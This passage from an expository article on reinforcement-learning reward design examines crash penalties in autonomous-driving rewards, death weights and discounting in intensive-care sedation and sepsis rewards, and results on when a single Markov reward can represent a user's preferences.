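(The audit prints −515.71 for the crash among pedestrians, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, which also fits the published indifference point.)

Seven of the nine reward functions, including the first three rows here, favoured driving over staying parked even if every trip ended in a crash. The town-driving function gave 1 point for each metre travelled and took away 0.00002 for total damage to the car. The remaining two of the nine, for the intersection and the pedestrians, had indifference points of 0.11 and 1.02 km per crash. None of the nine required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's, and even the strictest would have favoured driving for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that driver.

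One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. The exact figures also depend on route lengths and speeds that Knox and colleagues sometimes had to assume, although other assumptions seem unlikely to close a gap that large.

Designers have a reason to keep the penalty low. A program that has just started learning crashes constantly, so under a realistic penalty its best policy is to stay parked, and it may never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a reasonably good policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true size as the driving improves. Either way, the designers would write down how bad they think a crash is and keep that number separate from the one used to help the program learn.

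### Tuning by trial and error

Researchers told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen the reward numbers in eight publications. In all eight cases, they had used the trial-and-error workflow that Hayes and colleagues described, adjusting the reward function until they were satisfied with the driving.

Trial and error can leave a reward function with a severity ratio that nobody would accept if they saw it. If the car seldom crashes in the simulator, its designers have no reason to raise the crash penalty, however low it is. Tuning also fits the numbers to the learning algorithm and amount of training the designers used, so the same numbers may produce different driving after longer training or in another town. Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of tuning. Designers may adjust rewards that serve only as training hints, if they keep them separate from the true reward. They may also change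 the true reward if watching the car has changed their minds about what they want.

Knox and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed mixed rewards for outcomes with rewards for driving in a particular way, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from someone who is behaving erratically. Even a reward for progress can hide a questionable trade-off. If the reward is the same for every metre towards the destination, a taxi that always stops halfway scores as well as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though Knox and colleagues would prefer the second taxi.

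One proposal is to use money as a common unit, because governments already put a price on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life was $11.6 million in 2020. At that price, a patient at the threshold of L = 75 would value relief at about $155,000. But a designer would still need to know what relief is worth to the patient, and the national figure for death may differ greatly from the patient's own.

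The audit describes driving research up to about 2021. In medicine, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) were still making a similar complaint in *MEDR*. They call the choice of weights in clinical reward functions largely ad hoc, and warn that small changes in the weights can profoundly change the resulting policy.

### A weight for death in intensive care

Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, trained and tested two policies on the records of 47,144 intensive-care stays. Each policy recommends hourly doses of opioids and of three kinds of sedative. The reward function for the first policy counted only the pain that patients reported. The second also counted deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Before discounting, the rewards for a stay add up to

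−(average pain as a fraction of the maximum) − w · (1 if the patient dies, 0 otherwise),

with w = 0 for the pain-only policy and w = 10 for the other. During training, a further term penalised doses that differed from the ones clinicians had actually given.

The researchers then measured how closely the doses recorded in each test stay matched each policy. A closer match with the pain-only policy correlated with higher mortality (+0.119), while a closer match with the pain-and-mortality policy correlated with lower mortality (−0.316). A closer match with either policy correlated with less pain. The researchers take this as evidence that a policy that ignores what happens after discharge may put patients at risk.

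But no patients were treated under either policy, and differences between patients could explain both correlations. The pain-only policy tended to match clinicians' doses for patients with many other illnesses, while the second policy departed from clinicians' doses as the number of illnesses rose. Patients with many illnesses are more likely to die whatever doses they receive. So even if the doses did not affect survival, mortality would be higher among patients whose doses matched the first policy and lower among those whose doses matched the second. Romero-Hernández and Camara acknowledge this kind of confounding and call their findings preliminary.

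The correlations also give little evidence about whether 10 is a good weight, because they compare it only with 0. The researchers chose the weight, along with technical settings such as the learning rate, based on how accurately the networks made predictions on held-out data. This accuracy measures how well a network has learned the rewards it was given, whatever they are, so it does not show how much worse death is than pain.

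The paper does not state the trade-off this weight implies, but readers can calculate it from the published settings. Without discounting, completely relieving the worst possible pain throughout a stay adds 1 to the total, and a death subtracts 10. Complete relief is therefore worth an extra 10 percentage points of mortality, and lowering pain by three tenths of the scale is worth 3. (In the earlier table, a 10% risk of death gave L = 9 because patients who died got no relief. Here the relief still counts if the patient later dies.) Romero-Hernández and Camara made w larger than 1 so that a death would outweigh any improvement in pain. This is true of a certain death, but doctors choosing a dose usually deal with small changes in risk. A ratio of 10 would also firmly favour A, the riskier of the two treatments.

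### How discounting changes the ratio

The ratio is 10 only if later rewards count in full. Romero-Hernández and Camara used a discount factor of 0.99 per hour. Pain reduces the reward throughout the stay, whereas the penalty for death arrives in the last hour, so discounting shrinks the penalty for death more. Seen from the first hour of a stay of T hours, the ratio of death to complete relief is

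10 · γ^(T−1) ÷ [(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1))/T].

With γ = 0.99 this gives:

| Length of stay | Ratio of death to complete relief | Extra mortality that complete relief is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 8.9 | 11 percentage points |
| 100 hours | 5.8 | 17 percentage points |
| 240 hours | 2.4 | 42 percentage points |
| 360 hours | 1.0 | 100 percentage points |
| 500 hours | 0.33 | More than any possible increase |

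For stays longer than about 15 days, a painless stay that ends in death scores higher than a painful one the patient survives. This reverses the order the researchers intended. A discount factor of 0.999 would have kept the ratio at 7.7 even for a 500-hour stay.

The ratio also changes during a stay. At the start of a 500-hour stay, relief from the worst pain for the next 100 hours counts almost twice as much as death. When 100 hours remain, the same relief counts only 1/29 as much. The ratio has fallen more than fiftyfold, but the patient's attitude to death presumably hasn't changed that much.

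The trained policy may not follow these ratios closely, because the length of a stay isn't known in advance and the training kept doses near the clinicians' own. But a discount factor of 0.99 is so common that designers may not think about how it changes the weight given to a death. Nearly all the driving papers in the audit also discounted future rewards, mainly to help the algorithms learn. Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their calculations because they regard it as part of the learning method, and they think a task with a definite end should normally be specified without it.

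### What the numbers in sepsis rewards imply

Sepsis, in which an infection causes organs to fail, is a common test case for medical reinforcement learning. Doctors must repeatedly choose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Xu and colleagues describe a standard reward function that gives 100 points if the patient survives and subtracts 100 if the patient dies. If the function has no other terms, rewards of 1 and −1 would lead to the same policy. The size of the numbers starts to matter when designers add other terms.

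*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of SepsisAgent, a language model that tries out treatments on a simulated patient before recommending one. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compares several reward functions, including one that uses NEWS2, a score from 0 to 20 for abnormal vital signs. The table compares both papers with the outcome-only reward and the sedation study.

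| Reward function | Survival | Death | Other terms | Further processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, in Xu and colleagues | +100 | −100 | None | No scaling or clipping |
| SepsisAgent, in Wu and colleagues | +15 | −15 | −10 for breaking a guideline, −5 for never deciding, smaller terms for organ failure and lactate | Multiplied by 0.1, then clipped to between −2 and 2 |
| NEWS2, in Tan and colleagues | 0 | −1 | −NEWS2/20 for every four hours | Discounted by 0.99 every four hours |
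| Sedation, in Romero-Hernández and Camara | 0 | −10 | Up to −1 for pain over the whole stay | Discounted by 0.99 an hour |

In SepsisAgent's reward function, survival and death are 30 points apart, so avoiding a 10-point penalty for violating guidelines justifies up to a 33-percentage-point increase in the risk of death. If the designers made the penalty strong because following the guidelines saves lives, they have counted part of that benefit twice, a problem that Knox and colleagues also warn about. The smaller terms also contain trade-offs. A rise of 1 mmol/L in lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, lowers the reward by about 1.5 points, as much as a 12-point worsening in SOFA, an organ-failure score that runs from 0 to 24.

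Clipping changes the preferences, although multiplying everything by 0.1 does not. Ignoring the smaller terms, a patient who dies after a guideline violation should score −2.5, but clipping raises this to −2. A violation therefore lowers the score by 1 point if the patient survives but by only half a point if the patient dies. In general, clipping has the most effect on the worst combinations of outcomes, where severity matters most. It is unclear how much any of this influenced SepsisAgent, because its adherence to guidelines had already risen from 78% to 97% in earlier training stages that did not use the reward function, and reinforcement learning added only about one percentage point.

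The NEWS2 reward has the same flaw as the driving rewards. Suppose a patient survives after three days with a constant NEWS2 of 5. The record has 18 four-hour steps, and each of the first 17 adds −0.25, so the total is −4.25, or about −3.9 with discounting. A patient who dies in the first step scores −1. Early death scores higher because it stops the penalties. Tan and colleagues used this reward only as a baseline. They trained four policies, and agreement with the NEWS2-based one had the weakest association with survival, which is consistent with this flaw.

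Designers also have to decide which deaths to count. Xu and colleagues count only deaths before discharge from intensive care in their standard reward. They argue that a system should be judged only on what it controls, and that a penalty for a death 60 days after discharge might teach it that stabilising and discharging patients is a mistake. Romero-Hernández and Camara worry about the opposite error, in which a drug makes a patient comfortable in hospital but contributes to a death soon afterwards. Wu and colleagues' simulator predicts death within 90 days. A patient would surely care about a later death that the treatment caused, but hospital records seldom show whether the treatment was the cause.

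Designers can leave some measures out of the summed reward. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a collection of simulated patients for testing treatment policies, bases its sepsis reward on organ failure and vasopressor use. It reports lactate separately as a measure of safety, so readers can see whether a policy improved either the reward or lactate while worsening the other.

### Rewards learned from clinical notes

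Tan and colleagues tried to avoid setting the numbers by hand. They had a language model read the discharge summaries of intensive-care patients with sepsis and score each patient's course from 1 to 5. A 1 means a sudden and possibly preventable death, a 2 means death after a long or irreversible decline, a 3 means survival with severe lasting harm, a 4 means partial recovery, and a 5 means good recovery. Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another (0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then used a version of the Bradley-Terry model to train a reward function that gives higher total rewards to patients with higher scores.

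The resulting policy did about as well on mortality as policies trained on survival alone. Agreement with it was more strongly associated with faster recovery from shock and more days free of organ support. These associations are observational, like those in the sedation study, but Tan and colleagues adjusted for age, severity of illness and, where the data allowed, other diseases. They found similar patterns in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

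The method still depends on numbers that the designers chose. The Bradley-Terry model infers distances between options from how often each one wins, but here the patient with the higher score always wins, so the comparisons give only an order. The size of the differences comes largely from a target gap, which the researchers set to increase by the same amount for each extra point of difference in scores. Moving from death after a long decline (2) to survival with severe harm (3) therefore has the same target gap as moving from partial (4) to good recovery (5), and the researchers did not ask patients whether they agree that these steps are equal. The two scores for death also seem to reflect how doctors judge the care, since a patient may not think a sudden death is worse than a slow one.

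Tan and colleagues then squashed the reward for each four-hour step into the range from −1 to 1. This keeps single steps in order but can reverse the order of whole stays. Suppose one patient has a disastrous step worth −3 and a neutral step worth 0, while another has two bad steps worth −1.4 each. The first total is worse, at −3 against −2.8. Squashing each step's reward with the function Tan and colleagues used, on its simplest scale, changes the totals to about −1.0 and −1.8, so the stay with the disastrous step now scores higher.

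Xu and colleagues have a language model write the reward function as computer code. They generate many candidates and select one using several tests, including how well its total rewards match a score for how each patient fared. That score gives 1 point for survival and up to 1 point for the share of the stay in which organ function remained near its starting level. A patient who dies after a stable stay therefore scores the same as one who survives an unstable stay. Human designers chose this one-to-one trade-off, although the language model wrote the reward function.

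### Testing how much the numbers matter

In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) proposes that researchers treat sensitivity to the definition of reward as a primary analysis, not a minor check. If small changes in the reward function lead to very different policies, Zhao argues, the study has found a problem with its specification rather than a best policy. Zhao also recommends recording who chose the objective and whose outcomes count, and holds that some exclusions should not be expressed merely as large penalties, because an optimiser can accept a penalty in exchange for gains elsewhere.

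For the sedation study, such an analysis could mean retraining the policy with death weights of 1, 100 and 1,000, and reporting which patients would receive different doses. It should also vary the discount factor, since raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the ratio for a 500-hour stay more than twentyfold. Romero-Hernández and Camara plan a fuller analysis of their settings. Each extra version takes more computing. Researchers can compare the doses that the versions recommend, but confounded records will still make it hard to say which version would save more lives.

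Comparing the two treatments requires no retraining, because a single calculation shows that the advice changes at L = 75. A designer who chose a ratio of 10 could publish that threshold beside the recommendation of A. A patient who would accept at most a 1% risk of death for relief would then see that the advice did not apply to them. For sedation, if the doses hardly changed between weights of 10 and 1,000, a hospital could reasonably use one policy for most patients. If the doses changed a great deal, the hospital would need to find out what its patients want before using either policy.

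## When can a numerical reward represent what a user wants?

An interviewer who runs a standard gamble and a designer who adjusts a crash penalty both assume that some reward function ranks the options correctly. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, generalised this assumption in 2004. His reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step.

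Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that, under a few assumptions about what the hypothesis means, it holds for preferences that satisfy five axioms and for no others. A designer can check the axioms one at a time against what a user wants, and some violations are much easier to repair than others.

### Five axioms

The axioms apply to histories, which are sequences of steps such as "took A, felt relief", and to lotteries over histories. Below, X ≿ Y means the user finds X at least as good as Y, X ~ Y means the user finds them equally good, and pX + (1 − p)Y is a lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise. The first four axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

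Completeness means that the user can compare any two lotteries, so X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. A patient may prefer A, prefer B or be indifferent between them, but a patient who cannot say how A and B compare violates the axiom.

Transitivity means that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. For example, if treatment A is at least as good for the patient as treatment B, and B is at least as good as no treatment, then A must be at least as good as no treatment.

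Independence concerns mixtures. For every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1,

X ≿ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≿ pY + (1 − p)Z.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the hospital will cancel the treatment and leave the patient in pain. The chance is the same for A as for B, so a patient who prefers A to B should still book A.

Continuity guarantees that if X ≿ Y ≿ Z, there is a break-even probability p at which pX + (1 − p)Z ~ Y. If X is relief, Y is no relief and Z is death, a standard gamble is used to measure p. No such p exists if the patient wants relief but would accept no risk of death to get it.

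Bowling and colleagues added a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, such as a week of tests, and let t·X mean that t happens first and X follows. The axiom holds if putting t in front of any two lotteries multiplies the difference between them by a factor g(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. To avoid assuming numerical utilities, they write this as an indifference between two mixtures. With g short for g(t),

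[1/(1 + g)] (t·X) + [g/(1 + g)] Y ~ [1/(1 + g)] (t·Y) + [g/(1 + g)] X.

Let X be relief, Y be continued pain and g = 1, so both fractions are one half. In the first lottery, heads brings the tests followed by relief, and tails brings pain without tests. In the second, heads brings the tests followed by pain, and tails brings relief without tests. Both give an even chance of tests and an even chance of relief, so the patient must be indifferent. A patient who resents the tests more when no relief follows would prefer the first lottery. That patient would need a g above 1, which the axiom does not allow.

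### From axioms to rewards

The Markov reward theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are rewards r and discounts g such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + g(t) · u(h).

Here u is a utility whose expected value ranks all lotteries, and the empty history has a utility of 0. Applying the formula repeatedly to a history of three steps gives

u(t₁, t₂, t₃) = r(t₁) + g(t₁) · r(t₂) + g(t₁) · g(t₂) · r(t₃).

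If the discount g is always 1, this is a plain sum. If g is always 0.95, it is ordinary discounting, and if g is 0 at some step, nothing after that step counts. In the theorem, both the rewards and the discount come from the user's preferences. A designer who sets the discount to 0.99 because that helps an algorithm learn is therefore deciding for the user how much weight later rewards get.

The first four axioms already produce a reward of some kind. They give every complete history a utility, so a designer can define the reward for a step as the rise in utility it brings:

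r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

If the reward for each step is the change in the utility of the history so far, the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. In this sense, the reward hypothesis holds for anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility. But the reward for a step then depends on everything that came before it. If each day can go in 10 ways, there are 10³⁰ possible histories of thirty days, and each may need its own number.

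The fifth axiom reduces these to 10 rewards and 10 discounts. For a history h and the empty history, the axiom implies that u(t followed by h) − u(t) = g(t) · u(h). Calling u(t) the reward r(t) gives the formula in the theorem.

Bowling and colleagues also show that, if g may exceed 1, a simpler condition from earlier work by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh can replace the fifth axiom. The condition is that X ≿ Y exactly when t·X ≿ t·Y. Designers can quickly test this by asking whether anything that has already happened could reverse the user's preference about what should come next.

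### When the past matters

Missed doses can fail this test. Suppose taking a daily tablet scores −2 because it causes nausea. Missing it scores −1, unless the patient has already missed two in a row, in which case the disease flares up and the miss scores −10. A patient who took yesterday's tablet would rather skip today's, but a patient who has just missed two would rather take it. If the only state is "on the drug", a Markov reward gives a missed tablet the same number every day. It can favour taking every tablet, favour taking none, or make the two equal, but it cannot favour skipping until the patient has missed two in a row and then favour taking the next one.

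The designer can repair this by adding a count to the state.

| Tablets missed in a row so far | Reward for taking | Reward for missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 or more | −2 | −10 |

The best policy is now to take only every third tablet. This loses 40 points over 30 days, compared with 60 for taking every tablet.

The count triples the number of states. The earlier model with five grades of pain and three possible side effects grows from 40 states to 120, or to 1,080 with a separate count for each of three drugs. Each state needs its own rewards, and there is less patient data for estimating what happens in each one. A designer who kept the full record of taken and missed tablets for 30 days would have to consider over a billion possible records. The designer also has to know that the run of missed tablets matters, rather than the monthly total, for example, and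 the system has to find out when the patient misses a tablet. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) develops axioms for the general case, in which preferences depend on a summary that a fixed rule updates after every step.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied a similar limitation in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They described goals in terms of behaviour, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. They proved that each kind includes goals that no Markov reward can express.

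One of their examples can be adapted to medicine. Suppose a patient takes a tablet of drug 1 or drug 2 in the morning and another in the evening, and must not take the same drug twice in a day. Let m₁ and m₂ be the rewards for the two drugs in the morning, and e₁ and e₂ the rewards in the evening. To represent this rule, m₁ + e₂ and m₂ + e₁ must each be higher than both m₁ + e₁ and m₂ + e₂. This is impossible because the two acceptable totals add up to m₁ + m₂ + e₁ + e₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If the evening's state includes the morning's drug, the evening reward can depend on it, which removes the problem.

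In another of their examples, an acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a situation that never arises. Bowling and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that two policies with identical results are equally good. This assumption does patients little harm, since they are unlikely to care what a treatment plan would prescribe for an impossible complication.

Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. Given a set of acceptable policies, it computes how often each policy is expected to visit each state, then searches for rewards that rank the acceptable policies above those that differ from them by a single action. They ran it on small random environments, most with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. Nearly every setting included sets that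 no reward function could express. Such sets were more common when the acceptable policies were less alike. These results don't show how often a reward function would fail to express a real user's goals, because users don't choose acceptable policies at random.

The same paper defines a goal as a set of policies and shows that a goal can be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward function working in all of them. With goals defined this way, a clinic might have to change a patient's rewards when it updates the probabilities. Bowling and colleagues instead define preferences over histories, without reference to an environment. If those preferences satisfy the five axioms, the same rewards remain correct when the probabilities change, so the clinic can keep facts and preferences separate.

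Designers can also specify goals with reward machines, which add a small memory to a reward function, or with linear temporal logic, which can express statements such as "never the same drug twice in a row". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a ranking of policies that both can express and Markov rewards cannot. Switching to logic also has drawbacks, since the paper gives another ranking that Markov rewards can express and linear temporal logic cannot.

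### What a reward number means

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that the field should relax. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow a distinction from linguistics to discuss the alternatives. They treat rewards as syntax, the form in which someone writes a goal down, and preferences over behaviour as semantics, the goal's meaning. A reward of 7 has no meaning until someone specifies how rewards combine over time and how the totals rank policies. The same numbers can therefore mean different things under different discounts, as the weight of 10 for death did in the sedation study.

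Abel and Ho also warn against combining goals by combining behaviour. The designer should instead combine the goals first and then plan. In their example, a rat has one best path for collecting a large cheese and a blue one, and another for collecting the large cheese and a pink one. If it averages the two paths, it may walk straight to the large cheese and miss both of the others. Similarly, if a patient wants both relief and a clear head, the best dose may not be halfway between the best doses for each.

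### A limit on the risk of death

Hospitals may prefer a limit on risk to a trade-off between risk and benefit. Suppose a hospital wants to maximise relief while keeping the risk of death at or below 0.3%. Treatment A has a risk of 0.5%, which breaks the limit, so treatment B ranks above it. Choosing between A and B by coin toss gives 65% relief and a 0.3% risk of death. This is within the limit and gives more relief than B, so the coin toss ranks above B.

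This violates independence. The rule ranks the even mixture of A and B above B, and B above A. But if B is better than A, mixing each equally with B should leave the order unchanged, so B should be better than the mixture. No value of L fits this ranking, because B is better than A only if L is above 75, while the mixture, worth 0.65 − 0.003L, is better than B only if L is below 75. The rule also violates continuity. Adding even a small extra chance of A to the mixture takes it over the limit, so no combination of the mixture and A is exactly as good as B.

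This is a constrained MDP, which has one reward to maximise and limits on the expected sums of other rewards. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) explains why turning the limit into a penalty does not work in general, even with the right penalty. In the patient's case the right penalty is L = 75, which gives A, B and the mixture the same highest score, 0.425. Maximising this reward therefore gives no reason to choose the mixture over the other two, even though A breaks the limit.

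Szepesvári also points out that randomised decisions are hard to justify to the people they affect. A patient assigned to A by a coin toss faces a 0.5% risk, whatever the average risk was before the toss. If the hospital applies the limit to the treatment each patient actually receives, it can remove A from the list of actions and use an ordinary reward function for the rest. In larger problems, though, even checking whether any policy without randomisation satisfies the limits can be computationally very hard.

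*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) proposes applying independence only to chance events in the environment, not to an agent's own random choices. This accommodates learning methods that reward an agent for varying its actions, but the 0.3% rule would still violate independence. If a patient received A or B at random, depending on what was delivered to the pharmacy, the mixture would be part of the environment and the order would reverse in the same way.

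It is less clear that users want such a rule. The rule favours a treatment with 51% relief and a 0.3% risk of death over B, which makes sense under expected utility only if L is below 5. It also rejects a treatment that kills 0.31% of patients and relieves all the others, which makes sense only if L is above about 237. Few patients would endorse both judgements. A hospital may have better reasons for a fixed limit, since staff can easily check it and it protects patients if someone sets L too low.

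Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, think such limits are common in nature. They accept the Markov reward theorem but argue that the goals of living things break its axioms. Body temperature and acidity have lethal limits, so they see an animal's drives as conditions to satisfy, such as gathering food while keeping the risk of death within a limit. That limit has the same form as the 0.3% rule. They also argue that evolution violates completeness, because nothing makes grass better or worse than grasshoppers. This second argument has little bearing on decision support, because a patient has to choose between A and B, while evolution has no user whose preferences it should serve.

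### Several objectives, risk and open options

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examined three kinds of goal and concluded that Markov rewards can express almost none of them. They presented the argument earlier in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*.

Researchers have proved that when a goal combines several objectives, a single Markov reward can match the ranking of policies only if that ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of the objectives. Suppose a clinic ranks treatments by how many of two targets they meet: at least 60% relief and at most a 0.3% risk of death. Treatment A meets only the relief target and treatment B meets only the safety target, so they tie. Suppose also that choosing between them at random with equal probability meets both targets, so this policy ranks above either treatment. Its expected reward is the average of theirs, so any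 reward function that ties A and B also ties the random policy with them. No reward function can therefore match the clinic's ranking.

Ranking treatments by their worst score is another rule that usually has no equivalent reward. It has one for this patient only because relief is less likely than survival under either treatment. The worst score is therefore always the chance of relief, so the risk of death doesn't affect the ranking and A comes first.

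These results count a reward function as successful only if it ranks all policies correctly, which is a demanding standard. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. They use the stricter standard because programs rarely find the best policy in a complicated environment, so the order of the other policies matters too. For a patient who has two treatments to choose from and cannot randomize, only the top choice matters, and any L above 75 leads to the same choice as the 0.3% rule.

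Attitudes to risk cause a different problem. Suppose a patient values n years without pain at √n. The first year adds 1 and the fourth adds about 0.27, so the patient would choose four certain years over an even chance of nine years or none. These preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility but violate temporal indifference, because the value of a good year depends on how many came before it. Skalse and Abate proved that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all possible sequences the same way can differ only in their zero point and unit. So a designer cannot find a new Markov reward whose total is the square root or logarithm of the old one.

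In an environment shaped like a tree, each state can have only one past, so a reward based on the current state can take the history into account. Adding a count of good years to the state has the same effect. With enough memory, a reward function can be non-linear in what happens to a patient, but no amount of memory makes it non-linear in the probabilities, as the 0.3% rule and the count of targets are.

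Skalse and Abate call their third kind of goal modal, meaning that it concerns what could happen as well as what does. For example, a patient may want to keep surgery possible without intending to have it. A designer who knows the environment can list the states in which surgery is still possible and penalise leaving them. But no single reward function expresses the goal in every environment, and if surgeons learn to operate on patients they once turned away, the list will be out of date. Skalse and Abate consider such lists contrary to the spirit of reinforcement learning, where a program should be able to learn in an unfamiliar environment. This objection is weaker for a decision-support system whose designers already have a model of the disease.

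A fixed reward for each action also cannot represent some goals about overall proportions. For example, a hospital might want to use several antibiotics equally often to slow the spread of resistance. A fixed reward for each prescription either favours some antibiotics over others or gives every mix the same total. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that reward functions that stay the same over time cannot express a broad class of such goals.

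Several separate rewards can express more goals than a single reward can. Miura proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that separate rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Bowling and colleagues reply that the extra goals violate at least one of their axioms. Depending on the case, this may be a reason to doubt the goal or the axiom. For example, a rule against taking the same drug twice in a day is sensible, and it violates the axioms only because the state in the evening doesn't record which drug was taken that morning.

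### Is one number enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence, including perception, language and social skills, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. People often confuse this claim with the reward hypothesis. To maximise cleanliness, for example, a kitchen robot would have to recognise utensils, remember where they are and persuade children to make less mess. They suggest that many different rewards would produce similar abilities, even one point for every round pebble collected. This is little evidence about whether a reward can represent what a user wants, since a robot could become very capable by collecting pebbles the user has no need for.

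Silver and colleagues also say that a single reward can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse preferences. The claim about risk seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, but Silver and colleagues let the reward depend on the whole history of interaction with the environment.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that agents should receive a separate reward for each objective. Some critics called this a straw man argument. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew and two co-authors pointed out that Silver and colleagues define a reward as a single number.

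They argue that a weighted sum can never select certain reasonable compromises. Suppose a third treatment offers 60% relief with a 0.3% risk of death. It is safer than A and more effective than B, but its score of 0.60 − 0.003L is 0.05 below the average of A's and B's scores whatever the value of L, so at least one of them always scores higher. A patient who cannot toss a coin between treatments might still want the third one. A defender of expected utility would answer that tossing a coin between A and B offers more relief at the same risk, so a patient who prefers the third treatment to both A and B needs some reason to dislike the coin toss.

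Vamplew and colleagues also argue that the brain doesn't give its goals fixed weights, because food is worth more to a hungry animal. Hamidi and Deacon, who share their doubts about single rewards, concede that this doesn't rule out a single reward, since a designer can include hunger in the state. The practical argument for separate rewards seems stronger. If a system has learned separately how treatments affect pain and survival, it can adapt at once when a patient's priorities change and show which trade-off led to its advice.

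Vamplew and colleagues move between three complaints that call for different remedies. One is that sometimes no suitable reward exists. For example, no value of L reproduces the hospital's 0.3% rule, so more interviews or faster computers would not help. The designer has to use a planner that handles limits directly, or ask whether the hospital really wants the rule.

In other cases a suitable reward exists but nobody can state it. A patient whose preferences satisfy the axioms has an L, even if they cannot tell whether it is 50 or 100. Vamplew and colleagues observe that describing a squirrel as maximising "survival" does not help anyone construct a reward that makes a machine behave like one. Bowling and colleagues have an efficient algorithm for constructing rewards from preferences, but it requires preferences that satisfy all five axioms, and people's answers to standard gambles often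 violate those axioms. They respond to such findings by distinguishing people's goals from their behaviour. This defends the theorem but gives an interviewer no method for finding those goals.

A reward can also be correct and known but hard to maximise. For example, a reward with a realistic crash penalty is hard to maximise for a program that has just started learning to drive. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how quickly programs learn. Designers can add training hints, which Abel and colleagues call "bread crumbs", or use a better algorithm, without asking the user anything more.

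Suppose a system recommends A to a patient who wants B. If the system's reward function gives B the higher expected total, the search for the best policy has failed. If A has the higher total, the designer can look for another L that is consistent with this and the patient's other choices. If the patient also prefers the coin toss to B, no such L exists.

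## Can an outcome be too bad to trade at any odds?

No severity ratio fits a patient who wants relief but would not accept any risk of death to get it. Some survey respondents answer this way, although many of them might take a risk for a larger benefit. For a patient who really would refuse at any odds, a designer might try setting L to infinity.

The expected utilities are then 0.80 − 0.005 × ∞ for treatment A and 0.50 − 0.001 × ∞ for treatment B. Both equal minus infinity, so the calculation can't help the patient who cares most about surviving choose between them. The philosopher Martin Smith gives a starker example in *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025). A doctor can cure a fatal disease with any of three drugs, whose probabilities of causing a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. If death is infinitely bad, all three drugs have the same expected utility, because infinity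 multiplied by any positive probability is infinity.

A definition based on preferences avoids this problem. Death is infinitely bad for the patient if they would rather stay in pain than accept any risk of death, however small, for relief. This breaks continuity, because the patient prefers staying in pain to a gamble between relief and death whenever the chance of relief is below 1, but prefers the gamble when the chance is exactly 1, so no chance of relief makes the patient indifferent.

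### Utilities with more than one entry

Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences without continuity still have a utility function if they satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. The function gives each outcome a list of numbers, called a vector, instead of a single number. The expected utility of a lottery is also a vector, whose entries are the probability-weighted averages of the outcomes' entries. The better of two lotteries is the one with the higher number in the first entry where they differ. This comparison is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words this way, letter by letter. With a finite number of outcomes, the vector has a finite number of entries, and adding continuity reduces it to one.

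Fishburn, in *Decision Under Risk and Uncertainty*, illustrates the theorem with a person's chance of dying and their chance of receiving $10. If the person would not accept any increase in their chance of dying, even for a certain $10, no single utility number can represent their preference, but a vector can, with the chance of survival as its first entry and the chance of receiving the $10 as its second.

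Designers can change the zero and unit of each entry without changing the ranking, as they can with ordinary utilities. They can also add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one, because the later entry matters only when the earlier ones are equal. So if a patient puts survival first, designers can use any number for death in the second entry, and the patient doesn't have to say how bad death is compared with pain.

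### Putting safety first

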